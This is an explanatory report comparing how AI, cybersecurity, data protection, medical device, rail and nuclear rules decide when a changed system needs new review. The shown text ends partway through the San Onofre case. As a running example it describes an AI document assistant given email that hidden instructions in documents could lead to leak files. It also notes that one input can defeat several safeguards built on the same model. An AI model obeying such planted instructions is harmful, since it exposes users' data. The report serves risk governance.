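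The provider makes all these judgments, but the code requires it to spread responsibility for them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider could use this structure to have someone outside the product team check every claim that a change is immaterial.

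### New functions under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its definition of substantial modification closely follows the AI Act's, but refers to cybersecurity requirements instead of the requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission issues first draft guidance*, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes its manufacturer.

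This act is more definite about new features. Its *Recital 39*, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, explains that added features typically give attackers more ways in. For example, adding an input element, such as a text box, obliges the manufacturer to check what people enter. A company cannot avoid the question of whether a new assessment is needed by bundling the feature with a security fix.

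The European Commission issued non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 practical examples, on July 27, 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the test for software includes whether an update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. A change in the likelihood or impact of a known risk also counts. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* notes that even a security update can meet the test.

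This is the most useful legal test so far for the document assistant that will soon send email. Leaking files through hidden instructions is a new attack scenario, whether or not the product team calls the tool a standard email connection. The AI Act's test would probably not apply, because an assistant that summarizes documents is not normally a high-risk system.

The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an AI assistant that people use only through a website, though it would probably cover the same assistant sold as an app. The Act deals with security, so an update that made the assistant give worse medical advice would not count as a change that needs a new assessment unless it also created a security vulnerability.

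### Data protection law and Snapchat's chatbot

Data protection law applies to almost any AI product that handles personal information. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's version of it, an organization must assess the impact of any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people before that use begins. The article highlights uses "in particular using new technologies". The organization must review the assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes.

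The regulation does not define "new technologies". A recital also covers new kinds of use that the organization has never assessed, and uses that need an assessment because of the time that has passed. European regulators' 2017 guidelines list nine warning signs, including innovative technology, sensitive data and vulnerable people, and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. An organization that sees such signs but decides against an assessment should write down its reasons.

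A British regulator applied these rules to an AI feature in Snapchat, an established messaging app. Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying users in February 2023 and to all users that April. Snapchat's users, many of them teenagers, could already send messages and pictures, but now they could also confide in a chatbot.

On October 6, 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over its chatbot, My AI. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's data protection risks before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had done a proper assessment.

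Snap completed a fifth version of its assessment in November. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that this version met the legal requirements and closed the case without a final enforcement notice. It said Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had suitable safeguards. It also described the investigation as a warning to the industry to assess such risks before launch.

Snap recognized that the chatbot needed an assessment and carried one out, but the regulator thought it inadequate. As with the GPT-4o update, the weak point was the review itself rather than the decision to conduct one. Outside correction can also be slow. Snap kept the chatbot running for the seven months or so between its general launch and the version of the assessment that satisfied the ICO.

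### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

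The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modified model needs a new report. Outsiders can hold a developer to its published rule, so the developer cannot easily reinterpret it to suit a product launch. But the developer may choose a loose rule in the first place. Later fine-tuning counts toward the computing threshold, so small additions can bring a model under the law, but crossing the threshold does not settle whether those additions amount to a substantial modification.

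New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The email tool probably wouldn't trigger either law, since both are aimed at catastrophes.

Colorado's 2024 law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, came closest to a useful definition for ordinary products. It would have required companies using AI for these decisions to repeat an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before the 90-day rule took effect. The new law is narrower, relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected, and appears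 to drop the impact assessments.

### Who decides, and compared with what?

The rules differ less in their wording than in how they deal with the cases that a company gets wrong.

| Rules | Who decides first | Baseline | Do small changes add up? | Must the company record a decision not to reassess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, or whoever makes the change | Initial conformity assessment | Unclear | It must document changes, but has no explicit duty to explain why one is not substantial |
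| Code of Practice | Provider | Last Model Report, or a reference model | Largely, through the six-monthly update | Yes, as a key decision in managing risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, or whoever makes the change | Original risk assessment | Unclear | Only indirectly, by keeping its risk assessment up to date |
| GDPR | Organization responsible for the data | Last impact assessment | In effect, because the test is whether the risk has changed | Regulators' guidelines call for it |
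| SB 53 | Developer, under its published criteria | Not specified | Not specified | No explicit duty |

In every row, the company decides first, and an authority can disagree later only if it learns of the change. If an authority investigates a harmful update two years later, it will find the company's decision much easier to judge if the company wrote down its reasons at the time. The company's own staff can also check written reasons. If the makers of the document assistant had to write "this change creates no new way to attack the product", someone would probably notice it was false.

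Under these laws, whether a changed system needs a new assessment depends mostly on whether the change is "material", "significant" or "substantial". None of these words comes with a number, apart from the one-third threshold for modified models. Lawmakers have reason to avoid numbers, since a fixed limit on retraining or added code would miss harmful changes of only a few lines. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance is easier to apply than the rest because it replaces the adjective with questions about particular effects, which an engineer can answer by looking at the product.

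## How do medical device rules decide when changed software needs new clearance?

American medical device regulators have spent almost three decades replacing the word "significant" with questions that an engineer can answer. A company selling a moderate-risk device in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get it, the company submits a notification called a 510(k), which has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

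Clearance covers the device as the FDA reviewed it. The company must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". It can't sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. The agency published its first guidance on this rule in 1997, because manufacturers and its own staff sometimes interpreted "major" and "significantly" differently. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidances on "Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a ..."* (2017), an official still described both words as subjective.

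The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission, and the decision matters commercially because review can take months. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined every AI device the FDA authorized in 2024. Half of those that went through the 510(k) process waited 151 days or more.

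### The FDA's questions about a software change

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers a flowchart. The first question is whether the change is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. If so, the manufacturer probably needs no new clearance and keeps its analysis on file. Encrypting a configuration file would qualify. If a security patch affects anything else, the manufacturer has to go through the remaining questions.

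Next, the manufacturer asks whether the change only restores the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared. Two of the FDA's examples concern nearly the same bug, in which a laboratory analyzer merges new records with old ones. In one, the specification was right and the code was wrong, so the company can fix the code and document its reasons. In the other, a badly worded requirement caused the error. The company has to rewrite the requirement, so the device no longer matches what the FDA cleared and the company must continue to the next question. Few AI assistants have a specification precise enough for this test, so a team that "fixes" an assistant's tone is usually choosing a new behavior rather than restoring an agreed one.

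The remaining questions deal with risks, safeguards and clinical performance. The FDA illustrates each with similar changes that lead to different answers:

| Question | Change that passes | Change that probably needs clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control? | Removing a measurement that customers ignored from a brain monitor | Adding a measurement, which the software could miscalculate |
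| Does it create, alter or require a safeguard against significant harm? | Calculating a surgical robot's movement more accurately, within the same safety limit | Widening that limit so that the robot stops less often |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Making a laboratory analyzer 5% faster by moving samples sooner | Making it 20% faster by shortening the chemical reaction |

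Under the FDA's question about new risks, a software change probably needs new clearance if it meets all three conditions. It must create or alter a hazard or a cause of one. The possible harm must be serious, such as an injury that needs professional treatment. The last cleared version of the device must not already control the danger effectively. The FDA tells companies to rate the harm before taking safeguards into account, so a team can't dismiss a new danger by pointing to a filter it plans to add.

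A new safeguard can be a reason for new clearance. For example, if a manufacturer splits an infusion pump's single blocked-line alarm into two so that nurses know where the blockage is, the FDA expects a submission because patients depend on that alarm, even though the change is an improvement. But an extra safeguard against a danger that the cleared device already controls probably needs no submission.

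The amount of code changed matters little by itself. Changing the company logo on every screen might alter many software modules without affecting patients, but a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need new clearance even if its claimed performance stays the same. The FDA treats a software change as a design change whether it is called a "hot fix", a "patch" or a "tweak".

A company that wants its document assistant to send email could borrow these medical device questions by counting a serious leak as significant harm. The change is not a security fix and doesn't restore an earlier specification. It makes hidden instructions in a document a new cause of serious harm, and the existing safeguard, a user who reads each summary, would not stop a leak. The change therefore meets all three conditions. Adding a confirmation box wouldn't avoid a review, because it would be a new safeguard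 against serious harm.

### Why improvements and passed tests still count

The FDA applies several principles alongside the flowchart. Under one, a company that changes a device with the intent to significantly improve patients' outcomes or reduce a known danger probably has to submit the change, whatever the answers to the other questions. A significant effect counts whether it is good or bad.

Reviewing improvements delays them, but someone has to check a company's claim that a change is an improvement, and a gain in one respect often brings a loss in another. A heart monitor that detects more of the dangerous rhythms may also sound more false alarms, which nurses learn to ignore. However, reviewing improvements gives companies an incentive to understate them, because a manufacturer that describes a major safety improvement modestly may avoid the wait for clearance.

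A change not intended to affect safety still needs to be assessed for side effects. For example, an operating system upgrade may disrupt the drivers that control a device's hardware.

Companies normally estimate risk from the probability and severity of harm, as in the cost rule. The FDA recognizes that the probability is hard to estimate for software. A mechanical part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a bug causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. If a company can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone.

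In the cost rule, that means ignoring *p* and looking only at *L*. This avoids the guess that makes screening so unreliable, and it is practical for a device with one narrow purpose. Applied alone to a general AI assistant, it would send almost every change to review, because people use such assistants for medical, legal and financial questions where mistakes can be severe. The FDA narrows the rule by counting only changes that create or alter a hazard, or a cause of one. A company could adopt both parts by reviewing any change that could plausibly lead to severe harm in a new way, without estimating how likely that is.

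Test results can only make the decision stricter. A company that decides against a submission has to confirm that choice with routine testing, and if a result is unexpected, it must go through the flowchart again. If the company concludes that a change could significantly affect safety, it must submit even if every test goes well. In the FDA webinar, which also covered changes other than software, an official said that a manufacturer probably needs clearance if it needs new test methods or different pass marks to get the result it expected.

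OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it relied on favorable test results to launch the GPT-4o update. The FDA's approach also avoids the circularity in OpenAI's framework, because a manufacturer has to consider what a change *could* do before anyone knows what it does. That still takes judgment, and a company that lacks imagination will miss some possible effects, but it can't skip the question because its test results were good.

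The manufacturer must also document a decision not to submit, and an FDA investigator can ask for the records. In February 2026 the agency replaced its quality rules with ones based on an international standard, ISO 13485. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for changes other than software, opens with a notice stating that the old and new requirements are substantially similar.

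The FDA may eventually learn about smaller changes. When a company submits a 510(k) for one change, it should also describe any others made since the last clearance that concern details the original submission would have included. Reviewers then see how much the device has changed overall, though perhaps years after some of the changes reached patients.

### Comparing each version with the last cleared device

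The FDA is clear that small changes add up, while the EU's AI Act leaves this uncertain. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the result with the version in its most recent clearance, not just with the version it replaces.

Suppose the FDA has cleared software that finds a disease on scans with a sensitivity of 94%, so it detects 94 of every 100 patients who have the disease. The manufacturer decides that a drop in sensitivity of more than 2 percentage points would be significant. It then releases a series of updates that each make the software faster but lower its sensitivity by 0.8 points.

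| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from cleared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared device | 94.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 93.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Update 2 | 92.4% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Update 3 | 91.6% | −0.8 | −2.4 |

If the manufacturer compares each update with the previous version, all three pass, and so would later updates of the same size. After ten updates, the software would miss 80 more patients in every 1,000 with the disease than the cleared version did. If the manufacturer instead compares each update with the cleared device, the third fails because the total drop in sensitivity is 2.4 percentage points (3 × 0.8), which exceeds the limit of 2.

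The longer comparison also makes a decline easier to measure. If the company tests each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 patients with the disease, two equally good versions will often differ by about a point, and occasionally by about 2 points, by chance. An engineer who checked each update in turn could therefore miss a loss of 0.8 points and honestly report no detectable change. A loss of 2.4 points is just large enough to detect.

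The tolerance in this example is invented, and some devices may have none. In one of the FDA's examples, a company changes the software that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The change affects sensitivity, which is enough to require a submission.

A company that makes several changes at once must assess them separately and together. This rule would have suited the combined changes in the GPT-4o update. To use the baseline rule, an AI company must be able to run the old version or at least have its full test results. If a firm builds on another company's model, the supplier may have withdrawn the version the firm reviewed.

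The FDA's baseline moves whenever the agency clears a new version. If the manufacturer submitted the third update and the FDA accepted a sensitivity of 91.6%, later updates could lose another 2 points from that figure. The FDA would at least have examined the evidence before accepting the earlier loss, but the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the current device with the one from three clearances ago.

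EU guidance on significant changes to medical devices is narrower. It covers older devices that may stay on sale under previous rules for a transition period, provided that their design and purpose don't change significantly. Its flowcharts generally classify a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic function as significant, and bug fixes and security updates as minor. This approach relies more on the type of change than the FDA's does, so it is quicker to apply, but a manufacturer may have to treat a harmless change to an algorithm as significant.

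### Approving changes before they happen

A manufacturer that retrains an AI model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for clearance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider determined beforehand. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

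- a description of each planned change and the performance the device should have afterward
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against pass marks set in advance, and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The FDA's current version of the guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once it has authorized both, the company can make the listed changes without new clearance if it follows the protocol.

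The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If an update fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the company must record the failure and not release the update. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it suggests limiting how far they can change.

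One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. An update that achieves this can go ahead. In another version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but has to submit the change, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

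AI companies could use the same rule for unexpected gains, which OpenAI's framework handles awkwardly. A company would list the results it expects in a plan and send any other result to review, even a welcome one. The person checking results against the list wouldn't need to decide whether a surprise is significant.

A change on the list can still need a new submission if the company departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It therefore needs a new submission. Without this requirement, a company could keep changing its measure of success until an update passed.

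The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version. Testing only against the original would miss a recent decline. For example, if one update raises sensitivity from 90% to 94% and the next lowers it to 91%, the device is still better than the original, but its sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower than that of the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with the latest version, small declines could add up over several updates without being noticed.

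*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers held the new version to the targets they had set for the original's sensitivity and specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. They also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the prior one for particular groups of patients. If they compared each update in a long series only with the version before it, accuracy for a small group could fall gradually while the overall figures stayed on target.

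Few manufacturers had such plans in 2024. Almarie and colleagues found them in the FDA's public summaries for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized that year (16.7%). That figure probably understates later use, because the FDA didn't finalize its guidance until December 4, 2024, after companies had submitted most of those devices. Regulators in other countries may also adopt these plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to do so.

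A plan of this kind would suit an AI company that regularly replaces the model behind a product. The company could agree on a set of tests with its risk reviewers, including tests on documents that contain hidden instructions, and let any new model that passes go ahead. The plan would not suit the email tool, because that tool changes what the product can do. Reviewers could approve a general plan to "add integrations" only if they knew which services the assistant would connect to and what it could do with them.

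### Do chains of equivalence let devices drift?

Critics of the 510(k) process worry that small changes can add up across products as well as within one. A company shows that its device is equivalent to a predicate, another company may then use that device as its own predicate, and so on. As in the sensitivity example, each step may be small, but the last device can be very different from the first.

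The chains of predicates mix different technologies. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of AI devices authorized by the FDA at fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Almarie and colleagues identified a primary predicate for 155 of the 159 AI devices from 2024 that went through the 510(k) process. Those 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Software that learned from data could therefore be cleared as equivalent to a product that apparently contained no machine learning.

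The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so four or five devices could be cleared in a decade, each by comparison with the one before. If each were allowed to be 2 points less sensitive than its predecessor, the total loss in sensitivity could approach 10 points.

Almarie and colleagues' figures show that this could happen, not that it has. A different technology isn't necessarily less safe, and the FDA considers whether technical differences raise different questions of safety before it accepts two devices as equivalent. An FDA rule also limits drift through unreviewed updates. If a predicate has changed under a pre-approved plan, a new device must be compared with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. A later version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

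Outsiders would struggle to measure drift even if it were common. Almarie and colleagues found that the public summaries of only 49 of the 168 devices included both sensitivity and specificity. To track accuracy along a chain of four devices, a researcher would need comparable figures for all four, but the manufacturers may have tested on different patients.

Evidence that companies change devices without the clearance they need is indirect. Almarie and colleagues cite a systematic review that found nearly one-fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised as having capabilities outside their cleared uses. Some of those companies may have added functions without clearance, while others may have exaggerated in their advertising without changing the software. The finding suggests that companies can interpret their clearance generously.

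Almarie and colleagues worked from documents written at the time of authorization, so their study can't show whether devices with long chains or non-AI predicates had more recalls. Recalls would reveal only some failures anyway, because a company typically recalls a device after someone notices a defect. If an update makes a scanner miss 24 more patients per 1,000, it may never prompt a recall, because each hospital sees a few missed diagnoses and has no reason to blame the update. The best evidence on small changes is probably in manufacturers' files, where they record their decisions not to seek new clearance. If the FDA examined a random sample of those files, it could estimate how often companies get the decision wrong.

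### The cost of waiting

Defenders of equivalence usually reply to critics that stricter rules would keep improvements from patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay beneficial updates to surgical AI. Waiting times support this concern. Almarie and colleagues found a median of 372 days for devices that went through De Novo, the process for new types of device without a predicate, compared with 151 days for those cleared as equivalent. Some of the gap may be because De Novo devices are harder to assess. Still, a company that can present its product as similar to an existing one has a strong reason to do so.

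Delay and drift can both harm patients, and a rough calculation allows them to be compared. Suppose a device scans 10,000 people with a disease each year, and an update would detect 2 more in every 100. If review delays the update by 151 days, the device misses about 83 people whom the updated version would have caught (10,000 × 0.02 × 151/365). If the device's detection rate has instead drifted down by 2.4 points, it misses 240 more people a year than the original did until someone notices. Which loss is greater across all devices depends on how often updates that seem harmless make a device worse.

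Delay is a good reason not to require clearance for every update, but a much weaker reason to let the baseline move. A manufacturer that has kept an old version and its test data can compare a new version with it in a few days, without waiting for the FDA. Regulators could require that comparison at every clearance, going back to the first device in a product's line, without adding much to the review time. An AI company could do the same by permanently keeping the tests from its first full risk review, alongside the results of the latest one.

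The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images and is harder to describe in a specification. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on August 18 asking for views on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterward. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. But the Chamber supported rating devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The email tool would raise the document assistant's rating on both scales without changing its model.

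## What happened when railways and nuclear plants used tests of significance?

Outsiders can seldom tell how often medical device companies wrongly skip new clearance. More is known about European railways and American nuclear plants, where companies also judge their own changes first, but investigators have later examined how they made those judgments.

### Six criteria for a railway change

The European Commission's Regulation 402/2013 covers changes to equipment, operating rules and organization on Europe's main railways. Whoever wants to make the change, known as the proposer, first asks whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer has to decide whether it is significant by considering six criteria in Article 4:

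- failure consequence, meaning the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- novelty, either to the rail industry or to the organization making the change
- complexity of the change
- monitoring, meaning an inability to watch the change throughout the system's life and step in when necessary
- reversibility, meaning an inability to go back to the earlier system
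- additionality, which brings in recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant at the time

The regulation contains no thresholds or weights for these criteria, so the proposer relies on expert judgment.

If a change is judged significant, the proposer must describe the system and its boundaries, identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that each is under control. It can show control by following an accepted code of practice, by matching a similar system with a proven safety record, or by estimating the risk directly. It must also appoint an independent assessment body to examine the work and write a report. The proposer may reject the body's conclusions if it records why, but it remains responsible for safety either way.

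If the proposer decides the change is not significant, it records its reasons and uses its ordinary safety procedures. No independent assessor has to look at the change.

### How a proposer reaches a verdict

Britain kept the criteria after leaving the EU. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, suggests an order for applying them. The proposer starts with additionality, because earlier changes determine how much the proposer has to judge. It looks back to the last time it went through the full risk process, or to May 2013 if it never has.

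Suppose a sensor 1,000 meters before a level crossing detects approaching trains, which travel at 90 km/h (25 meters per second). Road users get 40 seconds of warning, and the crossing needs at least 30. The railway raises the speed limit to 108 km/h, which cuts the warning to 33 seconds. After a year, it installs barriers that start closing 6 seconds later. Each change is acceptable by itself, since the new barriers would have left 34 seconds at the old speed limit, but together they leave 27. The regulator forbids proposers to split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the full process, but nobody did that here. Two teams could have made these changes without knowing about each other.

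Next, the proposer uses the change's novelty and complexity to judge how uncertain the outcome is, and considers this uncertainty alongside the worst credible consequence. The change is significant if both are high and not significant if both are low. In between, the proposer considers whether it could notice a problem and intervene in time. Installing monitoring equipment isn't enough, because somebody also has to respond to the warnings.

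The regulator gives the example of a railway that replaces signaling based on fixed trackside markers with a system that gives drivers their instructions in the cab. It classes this change as significant, and the railway must assess the resulting changes to its operating rules at the same time. The proposer hardly needs the other criteria to reach this decision, because the change affects trains, track equipment and drivers' habits at once, and a failure could cause a collision.

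In a second, harder example, a railway replaces many detailed safety standards with a few principles and relies on trained staff to apply them. The regulator says only that this *could* be significant, and that the same organizational change may be significant at one company but not at another. The answer may depend on monitoring. The risk is much smaller if managers would learn within days that staff were misapplying a principle than if they would learn from an accident.

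As a shortcut, the Office of Rail and Road also says a proposer can reasonably call a change not significant if it is confident that it has identified all the important hazards and either knows how to control them or expects controlling them to be straightforward. This is sensible advice for an experienced team, but a team that has overlooked a hazard may feel just as confident as one that hasn't.

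### The rail agency's 2018 review

The European Union Agency for Railways sent a questionnaire about the method to 115 organizations in late 2017. They were 28 national safety authorities, 65 assessment bodies and 22 other bodies that certify companies responsible for maintaining rail vehicles. After several deadline extensions, 38 had replied.

Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, concludes from the replies that proposers judged only 2 to 5% of changes significant. Jovicic writes that the distinction between significant and non-significant changes was "being completely misused", although a low figure might be correct, since most changes to a railway are presumably minor. Companies generally used the criteria to justify calling changes "not significant" and so avoid the formal process and the independent assessor. Some were put off by the cost, and many feared exposing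 internal problems, even though assessors have a duty of confidentiality.

The written justifications were "usually very poor or non-existent". Those that existed were rough hazard analyses or forms with a few words of explanation beside each of the six criteria. Many companies treated the duty to keep adequate documentation as "permission to do nothing". As a result, nobody could be sure that the companies had identified and controlled the risks of the changes they had cleared.

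Jovicic reports that people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change, depending on their previous experience. Companies found operational and organizational changes especially difficult and classified almost all of them as not significant. Most of the changes they classified as significant were technical.

Classifying a change as "significant" didn't guarantee a useful review. Companies often carried out the risk assessment at the end of a project, sometimes with backdated "cosmetic documents", and brought in the assessor after freezing the design. The assessor could then comment on the proposer's choices but rarely influence them. A review that late is less likely to prevent harm and looks like a waste of money, so companies that call the assessor too late will conclude from experience that assessors don't help.

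The agency nevertheless found no reason to revise the method urgently. It pointed to the companies that applied the method well, which it estimated at no more than 10 to 15% of train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies, and argued that most of the others needed training and time. This reading is generous, because those companies show only that the method can work when capable companies apply it, and a screening rule also has to work for companies that would prefer not to be reviewed.

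### How far to trust the survey

Only a third of the organizations replied, and 16 of the 28 national authorities did not, although the law obliged them to help. The agency didn't survey railway companies separately, so it heard about their motives mostly from the people who supervise or assess them. At least 21 of the 38 replies came from assessment bodies, which get more work when companies declare more changes significant and so have a reason to think companies declare too few.

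Still, the national authorities do not have that incentive, and they accepted the overall picture when the agency presented a draft. Some authorities and assessors even thought it made the large railways look better than they were. Several authorities that had not replied said the situation in their countries was the same.

The more serious gap is that nobody re-examined a sample of the cleared changes to see how many were misjudged. Even a low error rate would matter. If a railway finds 2 to 5% of 1,000 changes significant, it sends 20 to 50 to an assessor and clears at least 950. If 2% of the cleared changes deserved the full process, the railway missed at least 19, about as many as the low estimate of 20 sent to an assessor. The survey shows that the reasons for clearing changes were often bad, but not how often the decisions were wrong or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

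Seven years later, in the agency's *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) acknowledged that the survey was old and had few respondents. But the agency had since issued more than 200 safety certificates to railway companies, and based on that experience they judged the 2018 conclusions "still mostly applicable". Proposers still concentrated on showing that a change was not significant instead of assessing its risks.

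The rule is also circular, much like OpenAI's framework. Michiels and Spanhoff point out that a company needs a proper risk assessment to show that a safety-related change is not significant. They suggest applying the same risk process to every safety-related change and deciding separately whether to involve an assessor. If that fails to win support, they would write clearer guidance for Article 4. They are undecided about how precise the guidance should be. They first say a quantitative aid such as a matrix could help, but later reject numerical thresholds. They asked the Commission for a mandate to revise the rules, and the six criteria appear to remain in force in the meantime.

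### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

Operators of American nuclear plants have to answer more specific questions. Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it would. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator compares each proposed change with that report. The operator can go ahead without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the technical specifications in the plant's license or meets any of eight criteria.

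| Subject | The operator needs approval if the change would |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analyzed |
| | 2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions |
| Consequences | 3. make an analyzed accident more than minimally worse |
| | 4. make an analyzed malfunction more than minimally worse |
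| New possibilities | 5. make a different type of accident possible |
| | 6. make possible a malfunction with a different result |
| Barriers | 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material |
| Calculations | 8. depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis |

A change to a nuclear plant requires approval if it meets any one of the criteria. The criteria also use a written report as the baseline, so others can use the report to disprove a nuclear engineer's claim that a change creates no new type of accident, whereas a railway engineer can call a change "familiar" from personal experience. People can still disagree about what counts as "more than minimal".

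The operator must write down why a change needs no approval and, at least every 24 months, send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary of each evaluation. NRC inspectors can also read the full evaluations, and the NRC (2001) lists a dedicated inspection procedure for them.

This baseline seems able to drift, though, because the safety analysis report counts as including changes the operator has made under the rule since the last update. If an operator treated any increase of up to 5% as minimal, ten 5% increases in the frequency of an accident would raise it by 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> = 1.63).

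### When software fails in several places at once

Digital upgrades are hard to judge under this rule because nuclear plants depend on spare equipment. Suppose two pumps each have an analog controller that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail at once one time in a million.

The operator now installs two identical digital controllers, each of which fails once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of those failures come from a flaw in the shared software, both pumps fail together about once in 100,000 times. An engineer who examined one controller at a time would see that each had become ten times as reliable, but would miss that the loss of both pumps had become ten times as likely.

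Such a failure could meet the sixth criterion, because losing both pumps is a different result from losing one. For years, operators and the NRC disagreed about when to count it, since testing can't prove that software has no flaws. In 2018, the NRC clarified in guidance that an operator can make some digital changes without approval if it can argue that a shared failure is much less likely than the failures in the safety analysis, and about as unlikely as other failures the analysis leaves out. The operator has to base this argument on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. The NRC did not intend this route for wholesale replacement of the systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling.

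Companies that use the same AI model for several safeguards have a similar problem, since an input that gets past one safeguard may get past them all.

### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over 50.59 involved steam generator tubes at San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the California coast run by Southern California Edison. The plant had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each with two steam generators. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin metal tubes inside the generators and boiled clean water outside the tubes. The tubes kept radioactive water out of the rest of the plant, so their condition was important to safety.

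The original generators were wearing out. Edison ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and installed them in Unit 2 in 2009 and 2010, and in Unit 3 in 2010 and 2011. The new ones did the same job and fitted into the same space, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the tubes were made from a different alloy. Mitsubishi also removed a central support column and changed the structures that held the tubes in place.

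Edison obtained license amendments for related changes to its technical specifications. It concluded that none of the eight criteria applied to the new design itself, so it did not ask the NRC to approve the design. In a January 2012 trade magazine article, engineers from Edison and Mitsubishi described avoiding prior approval as the major premise of the project. They had therefore designed the generators to closely match the old ones in form, fit and function.

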